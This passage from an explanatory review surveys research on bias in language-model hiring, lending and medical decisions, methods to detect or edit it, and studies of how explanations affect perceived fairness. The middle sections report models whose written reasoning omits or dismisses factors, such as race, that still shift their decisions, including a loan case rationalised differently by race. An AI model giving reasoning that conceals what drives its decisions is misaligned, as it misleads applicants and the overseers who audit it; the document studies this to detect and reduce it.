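$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{93^2}{355} \approx 24.4$$

If religion made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 and 24.4 less than once in a million. The lender can therefore be confident that religion shifts the model's decisions. But it can't tell which of the 224 applicants were approved because of religion, since perhaps 131 of them were approved by chance, like the 131 on the other side.

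Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used a slightly more cautious version of the formula on 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of resumes for each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted only the candidate with the typically white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the typically Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. No later model significantly favoured white names. Several favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex. A finding about one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next. The models answered with one word, so the study can't show whether their reasoning would have disclosed any bias.

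Young and Matthews found almost no bias in medicine. They gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain, varying race and sex, and none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The choice of model and settings affected responses far more than race or sex did. Across models and settings, the same white male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. The study could rule out differences larger than one point on a ten-point scale in how severe the models judged the pain to be. The evidence on opioids is weaker, since one part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

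### Searching for unstated biases

The hiring study looked for bias based on race and gender because people already worry about those factors. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a program that also looks for factors nobody has proposed. They tested it on seven models and three tasks, using 1,336 resumes for a job, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications.

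The program first shows 30 of the applications to a language model, which suggests factors that might sway a decision. For each factor, another model writes two versions of every application, one with the factor and one without, and a third model removes factors whose versions differ in other ways. The program then collects the target model's decisions and reasoning in stages, dropping a factor when the reasoning often cites it or when a significant result has become unlikely. Testing more factors makes a chance finding more likely, so the significance threshold gets stricter as the number of factors grows. With 50 factors, it is 0.001 instead of 0.05.

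An unverbalized bias has to meet two conditions. Let $D^+$ be the applications that the model accepts only with the factor $c$, and $D^-$ those that it accepts only without it. The first condition is that $D^+$ and $D^-$ differ in size by more than McNemar's test allows for chance. The second concerns the flipped pairs only. Let $V_c(x)$ be 1 if the reasoning for either version of application $x$ cites the factor as a justification, and 0 otherwise. Then

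$$\frac{1}{|D^+ \cup D^-|} \sum_{x \in D^+ \cup D^-} V_c(x) \leq 0.3$$

The reasoning may cite the factor in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. Repeating a fact from the application doesn't count as citing it.

Arcuschin and colleagues found 52 such effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All those concerning gender favoured women, and all those concerning race or ethnicity favoured minorities. These are the examples for which they describe a flipped pair:

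| Task and model | Version the model favoured | Effect, in points | Flipped pairs citing the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Ethnic minority | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female | 4.3 | 10.9% |
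| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Speaks Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

In the pair for the first row, a janitor states an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude reasoned that the figure was far too high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Both remarks about the income are defensible, so neither text on its own reveals that Claude judged the same income differently when the applicant's race changed.

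Models openly cited most of the factors that the program proposed. On the loan task, the citation filter removed 97% of the proposed factors for QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, and about the same share for a related model without that training. Many of the cited factors were ordinary, such as a job applicant's international experience. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It had no unverbalized biases in admissions.

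However, a model can mention a factor and still misstate its influence. When Grok judged loans, its reasoning sometimes listed an applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant to the decision. The program counts such a dismissal as disclosing the factor, even if the background shifts the decisions anyway and the reasoning is false. The count of unverbalized biases therefore leaves out some cases that would mislead a reader even more than silence would.

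The 30% threshold can also err in the other direction. In the invented loan example, chance could account for 131 flips each way, which leaves an excess of 93. A model that cited religion only in the 93 cases where it made a difference would have a citation rate of 26%, below the threshold. The rates in the table are much lower than that, so the main finding still holds, but a rate of 25% would be hard to interpret.

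To test the program, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and either conceal or state its reason. The program found 85% of the concealed biases and never mistook a stated one for a concealed one. But it can find only biases that the first model suggests, and it misses small effects because its standard of proof is strict.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and they leave it to others to judge whether a shift is unjust. For example, a bank might have no good reason to prefer formal prose in a loan application, but a university could reasonably care how well an applicant writes. Even for race and gender, Arcuschin and colleagues recommend treating each result as a candidate for further audit, not as a finding of discrimination.

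### Editing what the model represents

Since neither instructions nor written reasoning solved the problem in the hiring study, Karvonen and Marks tried to change the model's internal workings. A language model represents words as lists of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in a series of layers. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a model represents race, the points for texts about Black people will tend to lie apart from the points for texts about white people along some direction in that space.

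To find the direction, the researchers ran the model on short artificial scenarios about people of different races and averaged the activations for each group. The direction runs from one average to the other, after an adjustment for how much each number normally varies. They then calculated where the two averages lie along it and took the midpoint, $m$. Whenever the model reads a resume, the program changes each list of activations $v$ to

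$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - m)\,u$$

where $u$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\langle v, u \rangle$ is the position of $v$ along it. Suppose the averages for the two groups are at 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. A resume at 5.5 moves back to 4, and a resume at 2.5 moves up to 4. The rest of the information in the activations stays the same. The program does this in every layer and for every piece of text, and makes the same correction for gender.

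The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could test it only on the four open models. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. To measure what the models lost, the researchers gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and compared the share of candidates they accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU score, before and after | Candidates accepted, before and after |
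|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the change in the smallest model. Even if it had gaps of 12 points by both race and sex, and the edit closed them entirely by raising the lower rates, the average would rise by about 12 points at most, but it rose by 13.5. Equal interview rates don't measure whether the model still chooses good candidates, so an employer that adopted the edit would have to check this separately.

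This repair works without an explanation. The researchers never learned why the models favoured Black and female candidates, or why a description of Meta brought out that preference. They only needed to know where the model represents race and gender, and they judged the result by its decisions. Because the edit involves no retraining, the model can't learn a proxy instead. The edit reduced the gap between Black and white colleges even though the direction came from texts that mentioned no colleges. That reduction is also the best evidence that the models had been responding to race and not only to the colleges' prestige.

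But the edit, like fairness through unawareness, could also remove a justified correction, such as the extra points for group B in the test-score example.

### Making stated reasons more accurate

The record of stated reasons is better when the question is about a model's decisions in general. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or a person earns over $50,000. A second model saw one answer and had to predict the first model's answer about a similar person. The researchers measured how much the first model's explanation helped:

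$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Explanations reduced mistakes in the predictions by 11% to 37%. A 30% reduction, for example, would raise accuracy from 80% to 86% by preventing 6 of every 20 mistakes. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that models have some access to how they decide.

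Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved, so the men died both times. But such cases were not typical. In the income task, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age than when they did not.

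These results are compatible with the hiring and lending studies. An explanation that correctly names income and credit history as the main criteria will predict most loan decisions, even if it omits a factor that shifts approval rates by 4 percentage points. Explanations can therefore score well on this measure by covering the large influences, while missing discrimination that has a small effect on approval rates but affects many people.

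Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to train models to disclose more of what influences their answers. They added cues to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the answer would have been without the cue. The researchers rewarded reasoning that led to correct predictions and had the model rewrite reasoning that did not. On one set of questions, the share of influential cues that the second model could detect rose from 12% to 87%, with few false alarms. The trained model might still defer to the professor, but its reasoning would now disclose the cue's influence.

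The improvement was only about 2 points on more general changes to the questions. Training also helped little with cues that argue against an answer, which is a concern because discrimination often means counting something against a person. But those cues relied on negative wording, and none of the tests involved social bias, so it is unclear how far the problem extends.

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, compared models' written reasoning with their activations. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from the activations whether a hint had influenced the answer. When the probe detected an influence, Llama 3.1's reasoning acknowledged the hint only 29% of the time and Gemma 2's only 23%. Training that rewarded agreement between the reasoning and the probe improved agreement by about a quarter on average across three tasks. On the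 questions with hints, the training changed what the models reported but not how they reached their answers. On multiplication problems, the models came to follow the steps they wrote down. A biased hiring model's decisions would become fairer only if training changed how it made them, although an accurate report would at least alert the employer to the bias.

Luo and colleagues change the decision to fit the explanation. Their program asks a model for an answer and its reasons, deletes from the question everything the reasons did not cite as an influence, and asks again. In the nurse example, it would delete the candidates' sex, because the explanation relied on skills and age. On questions with planted hints, the correlation between a factor's real influence and how often the explanations cited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. On questions about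 social stereotypes, the gains were smaller and less certain. The number of influential factors missing from the explanations fell from 12 to 6 for the largest model tested, but did not fall for a smaller model, whose explanations cited different factors each time.

An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to list the possible biases in advance. But it treats the facts in an application as independent. If the explanation gives a candidate's college as a reason, the college stays in the application, and the Howard and Georgetown experiment suggests that the model could still respond to race.

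### What paired inputs cannot show

Paired inputs can show that changing some words changes a model's decisions, but not what the model responded to in those words. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) produced male and female versions of 2,484 resumes and asked five older models to estimate a salary. Every model gave estimates 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. The versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in typically gendered descriptions, such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. When the researchers varied the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns, the latter accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The models' written rationales described women in warmer terms, but mostly because they repeated words the researchers had put in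 the resumes.

A name may also suggest a person's class, age or country of birth. Young and Matthews recommend using several names for each group to avoid mistaking the peculiarities of one name for an effect of race. As with approval rates, opposite effects can cancel out, so McNemar's test may not detect bias if a model favours women for some jobs and men for others.

It is also unclear how the bias affected the decision about Todd Baker. His name may have led the model to judge his military career more harshly as it wrote, and that reasoning may then have led to the rejection. Or the model may have been inclined to reject him from the start and produced reasons to match. The two texts alone can't show which happened. Hong and colleagues tested this for arithmetic by changing a number in the model's written working and checking whether the final sum changed accordingly. An equivalent test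 for hiring would put the reasoning about Baker under Williams's name and check whether the model then rejected her.

Karvonen and Marks looked inside a few models and found signs that features related to race and gender were active in the later layers, even when the written reasoning didn't mention race or gender. They drew no firm conclusion because they had examined so few models and their attempts to predict from these features which instructions against bias would fail gave inconsistent results.

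## Surveys of how explanations change perceived fairness

Most studies of how explanations affect perceived fairness use vignettes, which are short written cases. Participants read about a decision, see one of several explanations or none, and rate how fair the decision was. Explanations raised ratings in some studies and lowered them in others, depending largely on what the explanation revealed, which kind of fairness the researchers asked about, and what they compared the explanation with.

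### How a vignette study works

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018), wrote about a fictional driver called Sarah. Her insurer sets premiums automatically, using customers' details and a sensor in the car. Sarah is 35, has driven for 17 years and has had one accident, which was not her fault. She drives 800 miles a month, a fifth of it at night, and breaks the speed limit about once every two months. The system refuses her the cheapest premium. Participants then read one of four explanations, or none:

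| Style | What Sarah learns |
|---|---|
| Input influence | A list of factors with plus and minus signs. Night trips have two pluses because they raised her predicted chance of an accident. |
| Sensitivity (a counterfactual) | She would have qualified if she had done at most 10% of her driving at night, or had driven at most 700 miles a month. |
| Case-based | Claire, a past customer much like her, had an accident the following year. |
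| Demographic | 29% of female drivers and 26% of regular night drivers qualified. |

Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair" and "I understand the process by which the decision was made". They also rated whether the factors were appropriate and whether Sarah deserved the result. The statements measure perceived distributive, procedural and informational fairness separately. Ratings of whether the process was fair and whether Sarah deserved the result correlated at 0.69. Ratings of understanding and fair process correlated at only 0.40, and some people understood a decision well but still thought it unfair.

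Binns and colleagues compared explanation styles in two ways: by showing each participant one style and comparing groups, and by showing each participant all the styles and comparing that person's ratings. The two methods gave different results.

### Which style people see

In the comparison between groups, 325 people each judged 12 cases, with either one explanation style throughout or no explanation. With two exceptions, the style made no significant difference. Another 65 people saw the same applicant refused by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. They rated case-based explanations lower for appropriate factors and fair process, most consistently when compared with the sensitivity style. In the loan cases, they were also less likely to think the applicant deserved the refusal when the explanation was case-based.

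Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style of explanation stop noticing it and focus on the details of each case. A customer who applies to several lenders might well compare styles, but most people probably receive one explanation at a time. The ratings compare one style with another, so they do not show that hearing about Claire makes a refusal seem less fair than hearing nothing. They also cannot show whether people judged fairness accurately, because the researchers invented the cases and no model made the decisions.

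In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) produced the same four styles of explanation from a working model whose bias they knew. The model predicted reoffending from the public COMPAS records, using race, age, the charge and past convictions. One version learned from the raw records and gave African American defendants a higher risk than otherwise identical white defendants. For the other, the researchers first altered the records to reduce the bias, which moved the weight on race from 0.177 to -0.036, close to zero, and left accuracy at about 67%.

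In the study, 160 American crowdworkers each saw one version of the model and one style of explanation. They rated, from 1 to 7, how fairly the software had made its prediction for each of six defendants. For two of the defendants, the raw model's prediction would have been different if their race had been different. Participants rated the raw model as less fair than the corrected one, and the predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others.

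Explanation style affected the second of these differences. Input-influence and demographic explanations are global because they describe the model or its training data as a whole, while sensitivity and case-based explanations are local because they concern one defendant. Local explanations generally produced a wider gap in perceived fairness between predictions that depended on race and those that did not, although only one of the pairwise comparisons was clearly significant. Readers can learn directly from a sensitivity explanation whether race was decisive for a defendant, whereas a global explanation shows only that race has some weight and leaves them to work out whether it was decisive.

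Case-based explanations again received the lowest ratings, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 people with identical records, of whom barely half had reoffended. The complaint was reasonable, because for 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical records had the outcome that the model predicted.

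Dodge and colleagues showed every participant an explanation, so their study cannot establish whether a biased model looks worse with an explanation than without one. It does show that some explanations help people notice a bias that other explanations don't make clear.

### Dividing real goods

Lee et al. (2019) studied people who had something to gain. In 23 sessions, 71 participants divided snacks and drinks that they took home afterwards. Each person assigned points to the items, and an algorithm from the website Spliddit allocated them. Participants rated the fairness of the result, then saw how the algorithm worked and a table of everyone's points, and rated it again. Finally, they could change the allocation and discuss it before a third rating. From the published figures for two subgroups, one can calculate the averages for everybody, on a scale of 1 to 7:

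| | After the result | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Result for the whole group | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The overall changes after the explanation were small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The average rating fell from 6.50 to 5.89 among the 44 people who had first rated their own share as clearly fair, and rose from 3.56 to 4.04 among the other 27. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even without an explanation. The study had no comparison group that answered the questions repeatedly without seeing an explanation.

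Interviews give better evidence that the explanation itself changed minds. Some participants had felt sorry for a person who received items that the participants would not have wanted, until they saw that this person had asked for those items. Others discovered that the totals were uneven, and 30 people said this was unfair.

The algorithm worked as designed. It maximises the product of everyone's points, which is a recognised standard of fair division but not the only one. In an invented example, one allocation gives three people items they value at 60, 50 and 20 points, and another gives each of them items worth 35. The products are 60,000 and 42,875, so the algorithm chooses the uneven allocation. A participant who prefers equal totals learns from the explanation that the algorithm follows a principle they reject. Eight people objected for this kind of reason, and their lower ratings reflect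 a disagreement about values rather than a misunderstanding.

Some of the higher ratings are harder to defend. Many participants felt responsible for the result because they saw how their own points had affected it, and 12 blamed any unfairness on the people who had entered the points. But some participants had spread their points widely while others had put them all on one or two items, and a person who had chosen an unlucky strategy might have had a fair complaint about the rule.

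### More information and higher ratings

The studies with the clearest increases asked mainly about the information itself. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, described a refused home loan to 397 people. The first group learned only that the company had refused the loan and had told the applicant promptly. Each further group received everything the previous one had, plus one more kind of explanation. Participants rated informational fairness, meaning whether the applicant had received an adequate explanation, and the system's trustworthiness, both from 1 to 5:

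| What participants saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| The applicant's details that the system considered | 2.93 | 3.10 |
| The same, with the factors ranked by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| The same, with three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 |

The list of factors alone made no significant difference. This may be because participants who saw the list were also told that a computer had made the decision, which the first group had not been told. Many participants also had new questions after seeing the list, such as why the system considered these factors and not others.

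The increase in trust was smaller than the increase in informational fairness, and Schoeffer and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find out why. In that model, more information improved ratings of its adequacy (a coefficient of 0.37), and people who found it adequate trusted the system more (0.78). But information also had a small negative effect on trust by another route (-0.09):

$$0.37 \times 0.78 - 0.09 \approx 0.20$$

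Among people who were equally satisfied with the explanation, those who had seen more of the system trusted it slightly less. The comments suggest that some had seen things they disliked, such as the use of gender.

The researchers did not measure whether the lending model treated groups equally, because they were not asking participants to judge that. The higher trust in the fullest condition could therefore be justified or misplaced.

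Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked separately how fair the information and the procedure seemed. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. The versions of the story differed in whether Kim received an explanation, whether a human checked uncertain cases, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. The explanation gave the weight of each factor and some counterfactuals. Participants in the "no explanation" condition still saw the list of factors, so the study compared more information with less, rather than with none.

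Explanations strongly increased informational fairness but had little effect on procedural fairness. Of the seven items in the procedural score, they seemed to affect only consistency, perhaps because seeing fixed weights suggests that the bank applies the same criteria to everyone. A right to appeal raised procedural fairness, while human oversight had no detectable effect.

The distinction matters because people's overall judgment of fairness depended more on the procedure. On a scale from -3 to 3, one extra point of procedural fairness went with 0.87 extra points of overall fairness, and one extra point of informational fairness went with 0.27. These are associations, not proven effects, but they suggest that a bank might seem fairer if it added an appeals process than if it wrote a longer letter. In the snack experiment, ratings also rose most after participants had the chance to change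 the result, even though only 22% of groups changed it.

### Explanations without content

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested whether fuller explanations raise ratings because people learn something from them. The study surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, chosen to match the population in age, sex and education. Each read three refusal letters from public authorities: to an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student who wanted to enter a master's programme. The letters came either from a named official or from a fully automated system.

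One group received no reasons. Another read only that the authority had decided according to the applicable regulations, which is true of any lawful decision and so explains nothing. A third group read the general rule. The last two groups read the rule and how it applied to the case. One of them was given a cause (the daycare centres the mother chose have no places), and the other a counterfactual (she could have had an offer if she had considered centres further away).

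Participants rated the fairness of the decision and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, from 1 to 7. Without reasons, the average was 3.2 for human decisions and 2.7 for automated ones. Each explanation raised it by this many points:

| Explanation | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to the regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
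| Rule and counterfactual | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Rule and cause | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The empty sentence produced nearly half the benefit of a real reason when an official signed the letter, and about a quarter when a machine wrote it. In the university case with a human decision-maker, participants did not rate the real reasons as significantly fairer than the empty sentence, and they rated the general rule as less fair. The rule in that case was long and technical, which may have put people off.

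Psychologists call such statements "placebic" explanations. Eiband and co-authors reported in 2019 that people could trust an intelligent system about as much when given explanations without content as when given real ones. Henning and Langenbach found that content mattered more, with individual reasons generally doing much better than the placebo. But an authority could attach the same placebo to a sound decision or an arbitrary one, so any rise in ratings from the placebo is unrelated to whether the decision was fair.

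Individual reasons also made people less suspicious of machines. The advantage of human decisions shrank from more than half a point without reasons to about 0.2 points with them. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) similarly found in two experiments that people thought rulings by an AI judge were less fair than rulings by a human judge, but that the gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret or the parties had a hearing.

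Average ratings in the German study were only around 4, the midpoint of the scale, even with the fullest explanations. The explanations made refusals look less unfair but did not persuade most people that the refusals were fair.

### Why an explanation can make a system look less fair

The reoffending study offers the best support for the idea that an explanation may expose a real bias, because the researchers knew which predictions depended on race. But those predictions were close calls, because a small change can only flip a prediction near the cut-off. A case-based explanation of such a prediction would show that about half of similar defendants had reoffended, and a participant might object to the weak evidence without thinking about race.

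A further analysis suggests that race is the more likely cause of the effect for the sensitivity style. Dodge and colleagues asked participants what they thought of using race to predict crime. Those who considered it unfair gave much lower ratings when an explanation stated that a different race would have changed the prediction. The third of participants who considered it fair or were neutral did not, and they rated the raw model no lower than the corrected one. Whether participants treated the same fact as evidence of unfairness depended on what they already believed about using race.

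In practice, few people would come across such a case. Only 23 of about 1,000 defendants in the data had a prediction that depended on race, whereas the experiment included two such defendants in every six. A person who read local explanations for six randomly chosen defendants would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one.

Fairness ratings can also fall because people dislike a feature, regardless of its effect on outcomes. In the home-loan study, some participants saw a ranking that placed gender last in importance among the 11 factors. Some of them found this reassuring, but others still objected to including gender. Of the comments on inappropriate factors, 72% called a factor irrelevant to repayment and 28% called it morally wrong. Several participants assumed that a system that considers gender must be using it against women, although it could equally be correcting a disadvantage,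 as in the test-score example. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore recommend that lenders explain why and how they use such information.

In the reoffending study, one participant who saw the corrected model called the software impartial but its use of race unfair. The corrected model's weight on race was close to zero and slightly favoured African American defendants. Neither study measured how much such objections lowered the ratings, or used a model in which removing the protected attribute would clearly have made outcomes less equal. The studies show that people react to the mere presence of a protected attribute, but not how many would change their minds if they knew its effect.

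Finally, an explanation can make a person feel reduced to a few numbers. The evidence for this comes mainly from interviews. When Binns and colleagues asked 19 people to think aloud about automated decisions, one complained that a statistic was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and left out the person's actual ability. Others said an applicant is not the same person as a past customer who failed to repay. In the snack experiment, one man accepted that the division was technically fair but said it had never felt fair, because he had not been able to tell the others what he wanted.

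Of the 267 people who read about Kim's loan, 40 approved of a decision based on facts, 17 wanted the bank to consider individual circumstances, and 44 commented on the merits or drawbacks of judging everyone by the same standard.

A lender whose ratings fall after it starts explaining its decisions needs to know which of these things has happened. Correcting the model should satisfy people who noticed a real bias, but not those who object to seeing gender on the list if it stays there. Removing gender might make outcomes worse. For people who feel reduced to a number, a conversation or an appeal may help more than any change to the model.

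### Favourable outcomes and group differences

People also tend to think a system is fairer when it decides in their favour. Yurrita and colleagues call this outcome favourability bias, and they described a fictional applicant partly to limit it. Without this precaution, the bias can easily distort a customer survey. Suppose approved customers rate any lender's fairness at 6 out of 7 and refused customers rate it at 3. A lender that approves 80% of its applicants will average 5.4, and one that approves 40% will average 4.2, even if both use the same model and the first approves more people only because its applicants are richer.

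Personal interest can still affect how people judge a fictional case. In the German study, parents rated the refusal of a daycare place about 0.15 points lower than people without children did, but the two groups' ratings of the other two refusals did not differ significantly. Perhaps parents could more easily imagine themselves in the mother's position.

Self-interest does not fully explain these reactions either. In the snack experiment, 15 people who had received their first choice became less satisfied when they saw that others had done worse. Until they saw the explanation, they had assumed that everyone got their favourite item. A lender's approved customers might react the same way to figures on who was refused, but an ordinary explanation of their own approval would not include those figures.

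Most of the vignettes describe refusals, because people are more likely to ask for an explanation when a decision goes against them. The results may not apply to people who get what they want, because they have less reason to examine a bad system closely.

Demographic explanations raise a related problem because they show that groups differ in how often an outcome occurs, and readers have to decide what the difference means. In the reoffending study, one participant found it convincing that so many people with more than ten convictions had reoffended. Another thought the percentage of African Americans who had not reoffended was too low and suspected that the data were biased. The percentages don't show whether a group difference reflects people's behaviour or how the police and courts treated them. Two people can therefore read the same figures correctly and disagree about whether the system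 is fair, as with the choice between demographic parity and equalized odds.

### What ratings of hypothetical cases can show

Random assignment makes vignette studies good at measuring how wording affects opinion. When thousands of people read the same refusal and only the reasons differ, the reasons must have caused any large difference in the average ratings. Rejected applicants may react differently, since study participants lose nothing, cannot appeal, and may read quickly. The 325 people in the insurance and loan study took an average of seven and a half minutes over 12 cases, or less than 40 seconds for each. The samples can also be unusual. In the home-loan study, the average age was under 26 and nearly half the participants were students. Ratings also do not show what people would do with a recommendation if they had to make a decision themselves.

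A vignette study could nevertheless test whether explanations help people tell fair systems from unfair ones. It would need four groups, who judge a fair or an unfair system with or without an explanation. Write $R$ for the average rating, with $F$ and $U$ for the fair and unfair systems and $E$ and $N$ for explanation and no explanation. The benefit of explaining is

$$(R_{F,E} - R_{U,E}) - (R_{F,N} - R_{U,N})$$

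If explanations raise both systems' ratings from 3 to 4, the result is zero, because people are happier with both systems but no better at telling them apart. If the fair system's rating rises from 3 to 4 and the unfair one's falls from 3 to 2, the result is 2.

Dodge and colleagues compared a more biased model with a less biased one, but included explanations in every comparison. Henning and Langenbach compared giving explanations with giving none, but did not vary whether the decisions were fair. A study could easily combine the two designs, but the researchers would still have to choose which system to call unfair. If they chose one that counts race against defendants, up to a third of the participants in the reoffending study might have disagreed with that choice.

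## Experiments on people deciding with explained recommendations

Many lenders, hospitals and courts leave the final decision to a person, who sees an AI system's recommendation and can override it. An explanation could help that person notice bias in the system and tell which recommendations are wrong. To test this, researchers take a system whose bias they know, give people its recommendations, show only some people an explanation, and compare the decisions. So far, explanations of what drove a recommendation have mostly failed to make decisions fairer, and have sometimes made them less fair.

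### Rental bids and the host's race

Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, asked American crowdworkers to act as travel agents bidding for rooms in New York. After excluding inattentive people, they had 459 participants. Each listing gave 21 facts, including the host's race, and the client had a budget of $200 or $250. Participants earned a reward based on half the difference between the budget and their bid if the bid was at least the host's asking price, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy was therefore to guess the asking price, which the researchers took from real Airbnb listings.

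One group bid without help. The other four groups saw an AI model's prediction of the asking price for each of the first ten listings. Two of these groups had a high-bias model, trained on the listings in the ordinary way, and two had a low-bias model, trained to make its predictions nearly independent of race. For each model, one group also saw SHAP values as colours, with red for facts that raised the predicted price and blue for facts that lowered it. With the high-bias model, the colours showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price by a relatively large amount.

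To compare clients with different budgets, the researchers divided each bid $b_i$ by the client's budget $m_i$. A participant's disparity is the average for Black hosts minus the average for white hosts:

$$D = \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{i \in B} \frac{b_i}{m_i} \;-\; \frac{1}{N_W}\sum_{i \in W} \frac{b_i}{m_i}$$

Here $B$ and $W$ are the listings with Black and white hosts, and $N_B$ and $N_W$ are their numbers. A negative value means lower bids to Black hosts. The ten listings included a matched pair that were almost identical except for the host's race. These are the median disparities:

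| | Matched pair | All ten listings |
|---|---|---|
| Low-bias model | -0.008 | -0.004 |
| High-bias model | -0.032 | -0.082 |
| Without explanations | 0 | -0.011 |
| With explanations | -0.036 | -0.023 |

On a $200 budget, a disparity of -0.036 means offering a Black host $7.20 less for almost the same room. Participants' bids were still less biased than the models' predictions.

The evidence that explanations widened the gap is moderate. If explanations had no effect, differences as large as those in the last two rows would each arise by chance about 3% of the time. Those rows combine both models. When the researchers compared the groups two at a time, they found no significant difference between the high-bias model with and without explanations.

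Wang and colleagues also measured how far each bid moved towards the AI's prediction. If $c$ is the average bid of people without AI, $a$ the prediction and $b$ the participant's bid, the AI's influence is

$$I = \frac{b-c}{a-c}$$

If people without AI bid $130 on average, the AI predicts $110, and a participant bids $120, the participant has moved halfway towards the prediction, so the influence is 0.5. When the AI's prediction was below the unaided average, participants with explanations moved further towards it for Black hosts than for white hosts, by a median of 0.045, compared with zero for participants without explanations. This effect fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that explanations made people more willing to accept a low price when the host was Black.

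The researchers think participants may have taken the explanations as a sign that the model had found a real pattern in the data. The pattern did exist. Among listings with similar characteristics, Black hosts charged an average of $135 and white hosts $162. Participants who wanted the largest reward therefore had a reason to bid less to Black hosts, and the colours highlighted it. The explanation may have revealed the influence of race, and participants may have used that information to increase their reward instead of treating it as a warning. Lenders and employers can have the same incentive when group membership helps them predict something they profit from.

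After the first ten listings, participants bid on ten more without the AI, and the five groups no longer differed significantly. Participants had used the AI only briefly and had not yet learned whether their bids had succeeded, so they had little opportunity to learn its patterns. The result does not rule out a lasting effect on people who use such a system every day.

### Loans, gender and women's colleges

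The rental explanations named race openly, but the bias was sometimes harder to see in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024). The study's 350 participants looked at loan applications from the lending website Prosper and judged whether each applicant would repay on time or late. The real records did not include gender, so the researchers assigned one to each applicant, such that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time.

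Some participants worked with a model that used gender. Others had a model that used the applicant's college, and some of the colleges were for women only. In both cases, the model predicted that two of every five women and three of every five men would repay on time. Goyal and colleagues measured parity as the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's, which gives 0.67 for the model alone and 1 for equal rates. The explanation, for those who got one, was a bar chart of how much each fact counted for or against the applicant. Compared with no explanation, it had these effects:

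| Effect of adding an explanation | Model used gender | Model used college |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | -0.89 | +0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of women accepted | -13 points | -7 points |
| Share of men accepted | -4 points (not significant) | 0 |
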